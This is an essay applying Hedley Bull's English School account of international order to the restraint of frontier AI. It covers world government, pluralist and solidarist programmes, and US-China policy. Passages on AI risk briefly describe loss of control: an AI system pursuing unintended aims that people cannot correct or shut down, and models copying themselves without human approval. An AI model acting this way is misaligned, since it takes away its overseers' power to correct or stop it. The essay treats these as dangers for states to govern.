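# The English School's institutions of international society as managers of AI risk

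## Hedley Bull's account of order among states without a government

The English School is a tradition in the study of international relations which holds that states can form a society, with shared rules and working institutions, even though no government stands above them. It grew out of the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics, a discussion group active from the late 1950s. Its members included the historian Herbert Butterfield, the scholar Martin Wight, the diplomat Adam Watson and a young Australian, Hedley Bull (1932–1985). Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977) is the School's best-known book. "Anarchical" here means "without a ruler", not "chaotic". The book devotes a chapter each to five institutions that keep order among states: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war, and management by the great powers.

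Bull never faced the question of whether those five institutions could restrain the development of the most powerful AI. Ndzendze and Marwala devoted a book chapter to the English School and AI in 2023, but little published work applies Bull's scheme to AI, so any answer has to come mostly from applying his criteria directly.

*Remembering Hedley* (Bell and Thatcher, 2008) gathers recollections of Bull. In it, his wife, Mary Bull, traces one of his lasting convictions to John Anderson, his philosophy professor at Sydney. Anderson taught that any society is a collection of different and often competing interests, and that government exists mainly to find compromises among them. International politics has competing interests but no government, so order among states needs another explanation. Bull also knew this problem from practice, having run an arms control research unit at the British Foreign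 Office during the Cold War. Thomas Hobbes had argued that people without a common power over them cannot form a society, but Bull thought this argument did not apply to states.

### Order, system and society

Bull explained what he meant by order in a 1971 essay that Bell and Thatcher reprint. Books in a row on a shelf show some order, unlike books in a heap on the floor, but a reader looking for a particular author needs the row arranged alphabetically. Social order is likewise a pattern that serves a purpose, so people with different purposes can disagree about what counts as order. The Jacobins disagreed with the court of Louis XVI about this, and Bull observed that the United States and Cuba did too in his own day.

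Bull defined order in social life as a pattern of activity that sustains three elementary goals, which people share in every society, whatever else they want. These goals are some limit on violence, some presumption that people will keep their promises, and some way of making possession stable. The definition is deliberately minimal, and even a cruel society can meet it.

Among states the three goals become restraint in the use of force, respect for agreements, and respect for each other's jurisdiction. Bull added three goals specific to the society of states. States want to preserve that society, for instance against anyone who would replace it with an empire, to keep their independence, and to have peace as the normal condition among them. He ranked peace below the other two because defending the minimum conditions of coexistence may take force. In the 1971 essay he also distinguished order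 from predictability, because restraints on violence can break down in a regular way. By that standard, if two governments answered each other's every advance in AI with a larger programme of their own, their behaviour would be predictable, but we could not infer from this whether there was order between them.

Bull also makes a basic distinction between a system of states and a society of states. States form an international system when they are in enough contact that each must take the others' behaviour into account. They form an international society when they also accept common rules as binding and help run common institutions. Shared values may help, but Watson recalls that Bull did not think them essential. Turkey, Japan and China traded and fought with European powers for a long time before either side regarded the other as subject to the same rules. During that period, they and the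 European powers formed a system but not yet a society in the full sense.

System and society are harder to separate in practice. The lack of a preponderant state, the fear of war and economic interdependence restrain states whether or not they form a society. Bull thought states could see from these facts where their common interests lay, but still needed rules for acting on those interests. He then conceded that even a bare system needs some rough "rules of the game", since nobody can trade or negotiate for long without expecting certain conduct from the other side. The difference between system and society is therefore one of degree, and much of the later argument about Bull is about where to draw the line.

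Humphreys (2017), in *Bull's political vision*, points out that Bull saw international society as only one element of world politics, alongside the struggle for power among states and the ties and conflicts that cross their borders. Bull wrote that international society had only a "precarious foothold". He also recognised a "world political system" that includes companies, churches, parties and other bodies besides states. He saw world society, the wider community of individuals and non-state groups, as mostly a prospect. In 1977 he judged that business and other private bodies mattered no more, relative to states, than they had in earlier periods. Humphreys and several other contributors to a fortieth-anniversary volume on Bull think this judgement no longer holds. It fits AI awkwardly because private companies do much of the development.

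### The five institutions

States follow rules more reliably when they build habits around them. Bull defined an institution as "a set of habits and practices shaped towards the realisation of common goals" (quoted in Buzan, 2004, *The primary institutions of international society*). Under this definition, an institution needs no building, staff or charter.

The balance of power is a distribution of power in which no state can dictate to the others. Bull called it a general balance when it holds across the whole system. International law is the body of rules that states regard as binding in their relations with one another. Diplomacy is the peaceful conduct of those relations by official representatives. Bull included war, though it looks out of place on the list, because states have used it to enforce the law and to stop any one state from dominating the system, and because shared rules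 limit who may wage it and how. In great-power management, the strongest states claim special rights and duties in keeping order, and the other states grant them. Astrov (2016), in *Great Power Management*, thinks this institution fits badly with the other four because its meaning is much less clear.

Bull's list of five institutions is less settled than its fame suggests. His 1971 essay names only four and leaves out war. An essay on the website E-IR argues that his five chapters on the institutions owe most of their content to Wight's earlier *Power Politics*, and that Bull's original contribution lies in his opening chapters on order. That seems partly right. Wight wrote at length about diplomacy, law and the balance of power, but his list of early twentieth-century institutions was diplomacy, alliances, guarantees, war and neutrality, and only diplomacy and war also appear on Bull's list.

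Sovereignty is the most surprising absence from Bull's five institutions. Buzan explains it by Bull's division of rules into three types. The first type establishes what kind of world it is, such as a world of sovereign states rather than an empire. The second sets the minimum terms on which states can coexist, and the third governs any further cooperation they agree on. Bull drew his five institutions from the second type, while sovereignty belongs to the first. He chose these institutions for their part in limiting conflict between states, which does not guarantee that they can also govern a technology such as AI.

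### Primary and secondary institutions

In everyday speech and much American scholarship on international regimes, "institution" refers to bodies such as the United Nations. Buzan proposed two terms to end the confusion. Primary institutions are deep and durable practices that states recognise as constituting their society, and that evolve more than they are designed. Secondary institutions are the organisations and treaty regimes that states deliberately create.

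Buzan borrows an illustration from the philosopher John Searle. A wall physically keeps people out, while a line of markers does so only as long as people accept it. Paper money works in much the same way. Primary institutions resemble the markers. They regulate conduct and also define who the actors are, much as the rules of chess determine both what a bishop is and how it moves. Buzan adds that the comparison with chess is imperfect because states are both pieces and players, and the players can reinterpret the rules during the game.

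An AI treaty or an international AI agency would be a secondary institution. Its strength would depend on underlying practices, such as treating a signature as binding. The English School knows less about secondary institutions than about the practices beneath them. The article *The political international society* criticises the School for largely failing to study organisations and regimes as subjects in their own right.

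Scholars have also tried to organize the primary institutions. Kalevi Holsti, in a 2002 paper that Buzan discusses at length, called an institution foundational if it defines the actors and their basic principles, as sovereignty and territoriality do, and procedural if it governs their regular dealings, as diplomacy, war, trade and colonialism do. Buzan doubts that the division holds, because war and trade have done much to shape what states are. He prefers to nest some institutions inside others, so that international law derives from sovereignty, war and great-power management fall under the balance of power, and diplomacy stands on its own.

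Buzan proposed this arrangement to start a debate and expected people to dispute it. If it is even roughly correct, Bull's five institutions do not succeed or fail independently. For example, a state whose lead in AI destroyed the balance of power would also remove the basis for the great powers to manage anything together.

Holsti and Buzan agree that the list of institutions changes over time. Colonialism was a central institution of European international society until 1945 and has since disappeared, while trade has become an institution. Holsti thinks war has decayed as an institution, because during the twentieth century people came to see it as a breakdown of international society and less as part of how it works. Buzan warns against confusing a change within an institution, which may be a sign of health, with the replacement of one institution by another. The content of sovereignty,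 for example, has changed many times, but the institution has survived.

Bull never set out criteria for deciding when a new practice counts as an institution of international society. Buzan asks whether the practice is durable, whether it rests on values that states share, and whether it helps to define both the players and the game. Basu-Mellish (2023), in *Returning to Hedley Bull*, would go back to a test of necessity, which admits only the minimum institutions that international order requires. The necessity test has an advantage for AI because it focuses on what order needs now rather than on what states have long done. It is also harder to apply, because showing that order depends on a practice means imagining order without it, whereas showing that a practice is long-standing only takes observation.

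### Order, justice and the critics

Bull put order before justice only in the sense that justice of any kind depends on order. He argued in the 1971 essay that people can enjoy rights only where order already exists. He opened the same essay by saying that order is not the only value in international conduct, "nor necessarily an overriding one". His argument does not imply that a government should always leave a particular injustice alone for the sake of stability.

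Bull was sceptical of anyone who claimed to speak for humanity. He distinguished justice between states, justice for individual human beings, and cosmopolitan justice, the good of the world as a whole. He thought the last had little practical weight because humanity has no political process for working out its common interest. Private spokesmen for "the spaceship earth" had not reconciled anyone's interests with anyone else's, whereas even a tyrannical government at least expressed the perceived interests of some part of the globe. Much of the case for restraining AI appeals to the interests of humanity. On Bull's account, such an appeal has practical effect mainly when states take it up, and by then bargaining will have shifted it towards their own interests.

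The best-developed criticism of Bull is that his account is Eurocentric. Humphreys reports that one contributor, Pasha, argues that Bull misread the anticolonial revolt. Bull took its demands to be for justice, which the existing order might accommodate. Pasha argues that they concerned order itself, because no order that preserved the institutions complicit in colonial rule could satisfy the people who had lived under it. Another contributor, Kaczmarska, finds that Russian thinking about world politics differs from Bull's picture of a society of states.

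Buzan, however, cites a study of China between 770 and 221 BC, when it consisted of rival states. The study found sovereignty, diplomacy, a balance of power and a form of ritual comparable to international law. At least some of Bull's institutions seem able to arise wherever independent powers have to live together. This matters for AI because restraint would not last long if Beijing regarded it as a Western arrangement, and Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) describes the United States and China as the primary contenders.

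Critics also object that the scheme favours the strong, because great-power management openly gives some states rights that others lack. Bull was aware of this problem and cited the Kenyan scholar Ali Mazrui, who held that the Western drafters of the United Nations Charter had put peace and security first and human rights second, while African and Asian states wanted the reverse. Bull also asked whether justice might sometimes require unequal rights, for instance between nuclear and non-nuclear states. His defence of the great powers depends on other states accepting their role, but it is difficult to tell whether those states accept it or have no choice. With AI, this difficulty would be acute for any country that had no leading developer of its own but was still exposed to the risks.

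The most damaging objection is that Bull may mistake self-interest for society. If two rivals refrain from attacking each other's satellites, they may be following a rule or may only fear retaliation, and the outcome looks the same. Bull claimed that rules and institutions help cause order, but Patomäki, also in the anniversary volume, complains that Bull never specified the mechanisms.

Bull's work suggests a partial test of whether states form a society. He noticed that governments which break a rule often feel compelled to explain themselves, and that doing so can strengthen the rule in the long run. A state that pursued only its own interest would have no reason to explain itself unless doing so was useful. Better evidence of a society is therefore a state that keeps to a rule when it would gain by breaking it, or that goes to some trouble to justify a breach. A joint statement is poor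 evidence either way if its signatories give up nothing by signing it.

Humphreys cautions that Bull's judgements were explicitly about "the present time" and that his forecasts ran only to the end of the twentieth century. Revising them in the light of AI is consistent with Bull's method. However, Bull was much better at classifying institutions than at explaining how they change, and that weakness in his method matters here.

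### Frontier AI and three tests

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. Three kinds of risk concern the society of states.

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which people use a model to do harm, for example to break into computer networks or help build a weapon. Another is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. The remaining risk is a decisive advantage for one state, a lead in AI so large that its government could impose its will on other states. That could happen even if the technology worked as intended and nobody broke a law.

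These risks threaten different goals in Bull's account. Misuse weakens the limits on violence. A decisive advantage endangers the independence of states and, at the extreme, the society of states itself. Loss of control is the hardest to place, because Bull's institutions restrain actors who can make promises and fear consequences, and an AI system outside human control may do neither. States could still hold one another responsible for preventing loss of control.

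Rivalry makes all three worse. Dafoe (2022) argues that security competition between great powers can induce extreme and even existential risks, and is among the hardest dynamics to govern. The Bennett School report takes a more hopeful view, arguing that "zero-sum" talk of an AI cold war endangers stability and recommending cooperation in carefully chosen areas. The two views are compatible, since states may be able to cooperate on some AI problems but still fail to do so where each side thinks its security is at stake.

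To restrain frontier AI, an institution would have to pass three tests.

Bull's institutions work on states. Where a company trains the AI model, a restraint accepted between governments can reach the people able to stop the work only through domestic law, contracts or political pressure. Governments may still be able to restrain companies this way. In the anniversary volume, Carr finds that states remain the key mechanism for governing cyberspace, despite the privileged position of private organisations based in the United States.

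A cautious government has little reason to hold back if nobody can detect when others break their promises. Carr's case is less encouraging on this point. International law has been hard to apply to cyberattacks because it is difficult to establish who carried them out, and states have fallen back on informal norms. The development of an unreleased model may be even harder to observe, since it need not produce a victim or any public event.

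It is unclear whether international society can act quickly enough to manage AI risk. Buzan describes primary institutions as rising and declining over periods that are long compared with a human lifetime, while developers can release a new generation of models within months. Existing institutions don't have to be reinvented for each generation, and a telephone call between two heads of government takes minutes, but the call helps only if it comes while the harm can still be stopped.

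## The argument that dangerous AI needs a sovereign, and Bull's answer

The case for putting rivals under a single authority is much older than AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes traced quarrels to three causes in human nature. Competition makes people attack for gain, glory makes them attack for reputation, and "diffidence" (distrust) makes them attack for safety. Distrust can lead to a fight that nobody wants. If two neighbours both prefer peace, but neither can be sure of the other and a surprise attack would probably succeed, each has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. Hobbes concluded that people without a common power to keep them in awe are in a condition of war, even when nobody is fighting. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace.

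Hobbes did not propose a sovereign over states. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons and eyes fixed on one another, but added that in this way they protect the industry of their subjects, who therefore escape the misery of people with no government. Grewal argues in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016) that Hobbes left out a world sovereign deliberately. Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed dominion over the whole world, so any educated man of the seventeenth century could have imagined a world state. On Grewal's reading, Hobbes expected a state well ordered at home to have little wish for aggressive war. Later writers who call for a global Leviathan, often because of nuclear weapons, have taken his reasoning further than he did.

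### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a reason for taking it further. He considers the possibility that, at some level of technology, civilisation would almost certainly be devastated by default. By "default" he means under present conditions, in which governments have limited capacity to police people before they act, the world has limited capacity for global governance, and people's motives differ widely. In one of his examples, an imaginary history, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could stop people from getting these materials, and a few of the millions able to build the bomb would use it. In another example, the danger comes from states. If a technology let a government destroy its rivals without retaliation, even a cautious government might strike for fear that its rivals would.

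Bostrom set this out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which describes two gaps in governance. Governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing serious crimes, and nobody can reliably solve the gravest coordination problems between states when vital national interests give each state a reason to defect. Bostrom thinks both gaps would have to close before the world was generally safe from such technologies. He treats this as a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, though other considerations might outweigh it. He does not assert that the hypothesis is true, but The Next Web (2019) reported that he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

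In a 2006 essay, Bostrom had described a kind of world order that could close both gaps. He called it a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world government, a global dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would qualify, as would a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

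Applied to frontier AI, the reasoning of Hobbes and Bostrom gives an argument with six premises:

1. Without a common power, governments cannot be sure of one another's intentions, and fear pushes each of them to get ahead of its rivals or to strike at them.
2. If AI keeps improving, a government or a small group will at some point be able to cause an irreversible catastrophe with it, on purpose or by losing control of it.
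3. Among the actors who reach that point, at least one will go ahead, out of malice, fear or error.
4. Agreements among independent states cannot reliably prevent this, because a state can break them when its vital interests seem to require it.
5. A single authority able to monitor and stop dangerous development everywhere could reliably prevent it.
6. The catastrophe would be worse than anything such an authority would be likely to do.

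The conclusion is that the world should set up this authority before AI reaches the dangerous point. The argument does not require a full world state. A body that only licensed large AI training runs and inspected data centres might be enough, but it would have to be able to overrule the American and Chinese governments. That power over the strongest states would make it a sovereign in the sense Bull cared about.

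### Why Bull thought states could bear anarchy

Bull (1966), in *Society and Anarchy in International Relations*, attacked what he called the "domestic analogy", the inference that states need a common power over them because individuals do. He had presented the essay to the British Committee in July 1961. Suganami (1985), in *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945*, sets out Bull's four reasons for thinking states can bear anarchy better than individuals can.

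A person in Hobbes's state of nature spends every effort on staying alive, whereas a state can defend itself and still leave its people room for farming, trade and learning. A state also lacks many of a person's weaknesses, since its sentries can sleep in turns and no single attack will destroy it. States are unequal, so a great power is far safer than a small one, while among Hobbes's individuals even the weakest has a fair chance of killing the strongest. States are also more economically self-sufficient than people and can survive with less cooperation.

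Bull also denied that rules work only under a government. Anthropologists have described stateless societies that keep order tolerably well, and Bull thought that states could do the same through their shared institutions.

Suganami objects that Bull does not make clear to whom anarchy is tolerable. Bull's point about farming and trade compares people's lives in two conditions. The other three points compare states with people, and a word such as "vulnerable" does not mean the same thing for both. The difference matters for AI because a pathogen designed with a model's help could kill millions of people and leave every state standing, while a rival with a decisive lead could end a state's independence without killing anybody. Bull's points mostly concern the survival of states, so they offer little reassurance about the pathogen.

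### What AI changes

Bull's answer to premise 1, that fear makes rivals strike first, depends on states being hard to destroy quickly. He relied on Clausewitz's remark that war never consists of a single instantaneous blow, and he admitted in *The Anarchical Society* that nuclear weapons had made this doubtful. Yet the nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war with one another for more than seventy years, partly because the strongest can hide enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. AI would weaken Bull's case further if it let one side find the other's submarines, disable its command networks and stop its missiles all at once. Governments can fear this without proof, even though it may never happen.

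AI also shortens the time a state has to respond. A government that saw a neighbour raising an army or building battleships often had years in which to arm or look for allies. With AI it may have months. It also cannot easily see what a rival's unreleased model can do, and it may fear that the rival's lead will compound. If a government believes that only an early response will work, it has to act on suspicion, much as Hobbes's individuals do.

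AI's effect on inequality of power depends on the risk. Bull thought inequality made anarchy easier to bear because the great powers had little to fear from most other states. If cheap models let small groups do great harm, the great powers lose some of that safety, and the world moves closer to the rough equality Hobbes described. A race for a decisive advantage increases inequality by making the leader safer and everyone else more exposed.

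Great inequality is also a problem for supporters of a world sovereign. Grewal points to Hobbes's distinction between a commonwealth that equals create by agreement and one that a stronger party acquires. Equals who fear each other have a motive to submit together, but a state well ahead in AI has much less reason to submit. If its lead did produce a sovereign, that sovereign would probably be the leading state itself.

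Bull's other two grounds hold up better. People can still live and work in peace while their governments compete over AI, which was Hobbes's own reason for thinking anarchy among states less miserable than anarchy among individuals. States are not self-sufficient in AI, because no country makes the most advanced chips entirely by itself. This dependence makes isolation harder to bear, but it also lets states enforce rules without a sovereign, by withholding what a rule-breaker needs.

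Bull's reply does not settle whether AI will become capable of catastrophe (premise 2) or whether somebody would then go ahead (premise 3). The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards a world of easily made nuclear bombs and warns against relying too heavily on governance. His doubt applies less to loss of control, where even a careful, well-funded developer could cause the disaster by mistake.

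The two sides disagree most about whether agreements among states can be reliable enough (premise 4). Bull asked only that order be tolerable, and international society has survived two world wars. His standard suits dangers that a society can survive and learn from, but not a final catastrophe, which would leave no chance to do better afterwards. Suppose that Bull's institutions gave the world a 99 per cent chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe in any one year, and that each year's risk was independent of the last. That would be very reliable for a diplomatic agreement, but the chance of a catastrophe within fifty years would still be about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99^50).

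However, the yearly risk could fall if states used the time they gained to make AI safer and to get better at inspecting one another, and the total risk would then be much lower. The calculation therefore supports a permanent sovereign only if the danger is permanent.

### World government as a remedy

According to Suganami, Bull objected to world government mainly because it may undermine individual liberty and does not guarantee peace where mutually hostile communities have to live together.

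Civil wars are good evidence for the point about hostile communities. Hans Morgenthau, a realist scholar of international politics, cited a count of 278 wars between 1480 and 1941, 28 per cent of them civil wars. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in 1949 that people obey a government mainly because they belong to a community that finds its laws just, and that the world as a whole had no such community. Morgenthau shared this view, but Grewal notes that the danger of nuclear war later led him to support a global state.

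Giving a sovereign control over AI would probably make the problem worse. A body with the sole right to run the most capable models would be worth more to capture than any national government, and communities that now compete from separate territories would have to compete for control of it. Bull was thinking of government in general, but this danger follows from his argument.

A sovereign's power to deal with AI would also be limited (premise 5). The American and Chinese governments already have sovereign power over developers on their own territory and could make it a crime to continue developing AI, but they may not know when to use that power, or may not want to. A world authority would be just as uncertain about which models were dangerous, and if it judged wrongly, no independent government would be left to act differently. Bull similarly argued that economic injustice and environmental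 problems have deeper causes than the political organisation of the world. His argument applies well to loss of control, which is partly a technical problem, but badly to a race between states, which is largely caused by the division of the world into states.

A world government could greatly reduce liberty. Bostrom writes that stabilising a vulnerable world would require "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing", which in practice means watching many people who have done nothing wrong. Immanuel Kant feared in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Automated surveillance might prevent that collapse, and dissidents would have no other country to flee to. If a world government had a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into a lasting tyranny, the risk over fifty years would also be about two in five.

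Bull also opposed a halfway solution. According to Suganami, he thought the League of Nations Covenant, the Kellogg–Briand Pact and the United Nations Charter had carried domestic ideas about controlling force into international law. In his view, they failed to control force and interfered with the balance of power. An AI treaty that obliged every member to punish an offender would be open to the same objection. A treaty that let states inspect one another and decide separately how to respond would fit his views much better, but it would leave more room for the defection that Bostrom worries about.

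### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

Most of the disagreement is about facts that evidence could in principle settle: whether a single AI failure can be irreversible, how early inspectors can detect dangerous development, and whether a world authority would hold together. The evidence is hard to get because supporters of a sovereign want to act before the events that would prove them right.

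Premise 6, that catastrophe would be worse than anything a world authority might do, is partly a value judgment. People will accept a considerable risk of tyranny to avoid extinction if they think extinction is far worse, because oppressed people may one day free themselves. They will accept much less risk if they expect the tyranny to be permanent and life under it to be hardly worth living.

Bull and the supporters of a sovereign both value order highly, but they want to preserve different things. A world government that kept everyone safe would still destroy the independence of states, which Bull ranked above peace. Among opponents of the domestic analogy, Suganami also finds a conservative preference for small adjustments over structural change. A reader could agree with Bull about how likely each danger is and still value independence less than he did.

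## Pluralists and solidarists on how much states can agree about AI

If no world authority governs AI, any restraint has to come from agreement among independent states. English School writers disagree about how far such agreement can go. Pluralists hold that states with different values can agree only on minimum rules of coexistence, while solidarists hold that states can share substantive values and enforce them together. A government that accepts the pluralist view should try to negotiate an emergency telephone line and a short list of prohibitions, whereas one that accepts the solidarist view could seek common safety standards backed by inspectors.

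### Bull's Grotian essay

Bull drew the distinction in "The Grotian Conception of International Society", a chapter in the British Committee's essay collection *Diplomatic Investigations* (1966). He based it on a comparison of two lawyers, Hugo Grotius and Lassa Oppenheim. Grotius (1583–1645), a Dutch jurist, published *On the Law of War and Peace* during the Thirty Years War. Oppenheim's textbook of international law, published in 1905, became a standard work.

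Bull asked whether states show solidarity in enforcing the law. By solidarity he meant that when one state breaks the law, the others treat the breach as their business and act together against it. He read Grotius as assuming that states have this solidarity or could acquire it, and Oppenheim as assuming that states can agree only for purposes short of enforcement.

The two assumptions produce different laws of war. Grotius allowed a state to fight only for a just cause, such as defending itself, recovering its property or punishing a wrong. A just war was therefore a kind of police action, and other states had a duty not to hinder the just side. Oppenheim regarded going to war as a political act that the law did not judge. In his view, the law applied the same rules of fighting to both sides and required neutrals to be impartial. Grotius also counted natural law as binding on states whether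 or not they consented, while Oppenheim accepted only rules that states had consented to through custom or treaties.

Grotius and Oppenheim also disagreed about who belongs to international society. Oppenheim counted only states. Grotius also counted individuals, who had their own rights and duties, so he could permit a war to rescue another ruler's oppressed subjects. There were powerful companies in his time too, and Kingsbury's *A Grotian Tradition of Theory and Practice?* connects one of his early works with the Dutch East India Company's seizure of a Portuguese ship. Grotius's view of membership suits AI rather well because a Grotian law could place duties on an AI company itself, while Oppenheim's law can reach the company only through its government.

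Bull suggested that the Grotian view might be premature rather than simply wrong, and that acting on it too early could do harm. If each side in a war claims to be enforcing the law, neither has much reason to treat the other as a legal equal, and the rules that limit the fighting may collapse. Kingsbury adds a philosophical reason for Bull's caution. Bull was a moral sceptic who saw international society as universal but divided in its values, so he could not follow Grotius's account of what law is.

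### Why pluralists prefer thin rules

Pluralists may care a great deal about human rights. Watson recalls, in Bell and Thatcher's collection, that Bull personally favoured liberal values as much as anyone on the British Committee. But Bull saw the world becoming a society of some 200 independent, culturally diverse states, and thought the United Nations had made their diversity legitimate by admitting them. Watson compares this to *cuius regio, eius religio*, the sixteenth-century German rule that let each prince choose the religion of his territory.

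The German princes could disagree about salvation as long as they left one another's churches alone. Minimal rules can survive deep disagreement because each government can accept them for its own reasons and gets the same treatment in return. Bull admitted in his 1971 essay on order and justice that governments that recognise one another's jurisdiction also enter a "conspiracy of silence" about the rights of their citizens.

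The Canadian scholar Robert Jackson defended pluralism at length in *The Global Covenant* (2000). He saw international society as a practical arrangement that lets people with different ideas of the good life govern themselves. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to protect the Albanians of Kosovo, without authority from the United Nations Security Council. Jackson objected that the unity of the great powers mattered far more than humanitarian protection in any one country if the two conflicted. Russia responded to the bombing by suspending its cooperation with NATO.

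As Kosovo showed, an ambitious rule can damage a modest one when governments fall out over the ambitious rule and stop cooperating on matters where they had agreed. Similarly, if the United States and China quarrelled over access to a data centre, either might stop warning the other about AI accidents.

Selective enforcement can also do damage. Bull pointed out that the Allies tried German and Japanese leaders after 1945 but not their own. Black African states made racial oppression in southern Africa a world issue, but no prominent group of states took up the rights of Tibetans in China or Nagas in India. Whether international society protected people depended on who had an interest in raising their case. Bull thought states would undermine international order if they put human rights first while disagreeing about what those rights were.

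Vague agreements are a further risk. In "The Revolt against the West" (1984), Bull noted that one could argue governments had debased international law by using "soft law" to hide their disagreements. A global declaration in favour of "trustworthy AI" could do similar harm if its signatories meant different things by the phrase and later accused one another of bad faith.

So far the pluralist case has been mainly about prudence, but Williams argues that pluralism may also be ethically desirable. He thinks people have ceded the progressive cause to the solidarists because they assume that any world society would have to be solidarist. His point bears on AI standards that go beyond safety, because if every leading model followed one approved set of values, the world would lose some of its diversity even if all the models were safe.

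### What solidarists reply

R. J. Vincent studied under Bull and at first defended non-intervention. In *Human Rights and International Relations* (1986), he argued that international society should uphold a basic right to life, including enough food to live on and safety from violence. He described basic rights as a floor under all societies, not a ceiling over them. A communist government and a liberal one can both accept that nobody should starve, so this kind of solidarism requires less agreement than pluralists tend to assume.

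Nicholas Wheeler went further in *Saving Strangers* (2000), a study of humanitarian intervention. He argued that force is justified if people face a supreme emergency and force is the last resort, proportionate and likely to save lives. He also showed that what states accept can change. When Vietnam overthrew the murderous Khmer Rouge government in Cambodia in 1979, most governments condemned the invasion, and Vietnam did not rely on a humanitarian defence. In 1992 the Security Council authorised an intervention in Somalia on openly humanitarian grounds. States had come to accept that they were allowed to intervene, but hardly that they had a duty to, and in 1994 the major powers let the genocide in Rwanda go ahead.

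A pluralist can answer that Somalia was easy because no great power objected. Andrew Hurrell's argument in *On Global Order* (2007) is harder to answer. He held that states cannot retreat to thin rules, because problems such as climate change and financial instability need rules that reach deep into domestic life. He also worried that powerful states would write those rules to suit themselves. Both points apply to AI. Rules on how companies test models before using them regulate domestic industry, and the governments best able to draft such rules have leading developers to protect.

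Bull moved towards the solidarists late in life. Wheeler and Dunne, in *Hedley Bull's pluralism of the intellect and solidarism of the will*, argue that he became increasingly aware of the limits of his theory. The usual evidence is his Hagey Lectures of 1983, in which he took seriously the claims of individuals everywhere and the idea of a world common good. Humphreys doubts that Bull's outlook broadened only then. Bull also saw opposition to apartheid as a cause that nearly all states shared despite their other disagreements. This example matters for AI because it suggests that states can show solidarity on one issue without showing it on others.

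Bull moved only partway towards solidarism. In the Hagey Lectures he warned that states which appoint themselves judges of the world common good, while disregarding what others think, are a menace to international order. A year later, in "The Revolt against the West", he wrote that Western and non-Western values were further apart than people had assumed in the early years of decolonisation. Leaders of colonised peoples, he argued, had framed their demands in the language of Western charters because they were appealing to Western powers, and they became freer to use other terms as their countries grew stronger.

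This should make us cautious about assuming that states share values because they use the same words. A country that needs foreign chips or models may endorse its supplier's principles without holding them. China has less need to do so because it has leading developers of its own.

In *From International to World Society?* (2004), Buzan objects that English School writers on both sides of the debate have tied solidarism too closely to human rights. He argues that states can share much more than coexistence without sharing liberal values. They may cooperate for joint gains, as in trade or large scientific projects. Their domestic systems may even become alike, but a society of monarchies or of communist states would be as solidarist in this sense as one of democracies. Buzan therefore treats pluralism and solidarism as positions on a spectrum. On his view, a safety agreement between the United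 States and China could be quite extensive without either country's political system moving towards the other's.

### Two programmes for AI

English School writers did not draw up the two programmes below, which apply their general arguments to frontier AI.

| | Pluralist programme | Solidarist programme |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop AI from causing a war or ending a state's independence | Protect people everywhere from dangerous AI |
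| Information | Governments warn one another of serious incidents | Governments and developers report test results to a common body |
| Rules | A few mutual prohibitions | Common safety standards for training, testing and use |
| Checking | Each state's own intelligence, plus any visits the parties agree on | International inspectors with access to data centres and unreleased models |
| Response to a breach | Each state decides for itself | Members act together, for instance by cutting off the supply of chips |
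| Use of AI at home | Non-interference | Governments answer to one another for abuses |
| Ground of the duty | Exchange between states | A duty to humanity |

Parts of the pluralist programme already exist. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Further prohibitions might cover AI attacks on nuclear command systems, or models that copy themselves without human approval. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 included unapproved self-copying in a list of red lines for AI, although they did not speak for their governments.

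This programme looks weak against loss of control. Warnings may come too late, governments may miss breaches, and a strict rule of non-interference would protect a reckless developer from foreign complaint. Pluralists can answer the last objection fairly well. A rule that each state must stop dangers on its territory from spreading to its neighbours is itself a rule of coexistence, and a government can demand that a neighbour comply without judging how that neighbour runs its society.

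The solidarist programme fits the danger better but requires much more of states. Inspectors who can judge an unreleased model may also learn commercial and military secrets. Collective enforcement is weakest against the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are. Bull observed that members cannot operate the United Nations Charter's system of collective security against the great powers. A body that punished only smaller states would repeat the selectivity that Bull described in human rights.

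The two great powers would also have to decide what counts as a fair rule. Bull distinguished arithmetical justice, which gives everyone the same rights and duties, from proportionate justice, which adjusts them to the purpose in view. If a treaty set the same ceiling on computing power for every country, the one with the best algorithms would keep its lead, so its rivals would probably want a stricter limit for the leader. Poorer states may care less about either limit than about getting access to AI. According to Bull, talk of a partnership between rich and poor countries gave way in the 1970s to a struggle over the world's wealth. Common AI standards could run into a similar dispute.

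A solidarist government would also have to accept its own rules. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, President Eisenhower insisted that the Charter's ban on force applied to America's allies as much as to others. Bull called this formal justice, which means applying the same rule to like cases. For AI, a government would show the same consistency by opening its own leading companies to the inspectors it wanted to send abroad.

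### Where governments stand

Donald Trump has set the United States against the solidarist programme. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, hours before talks with Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, he again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that he acknowledged the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

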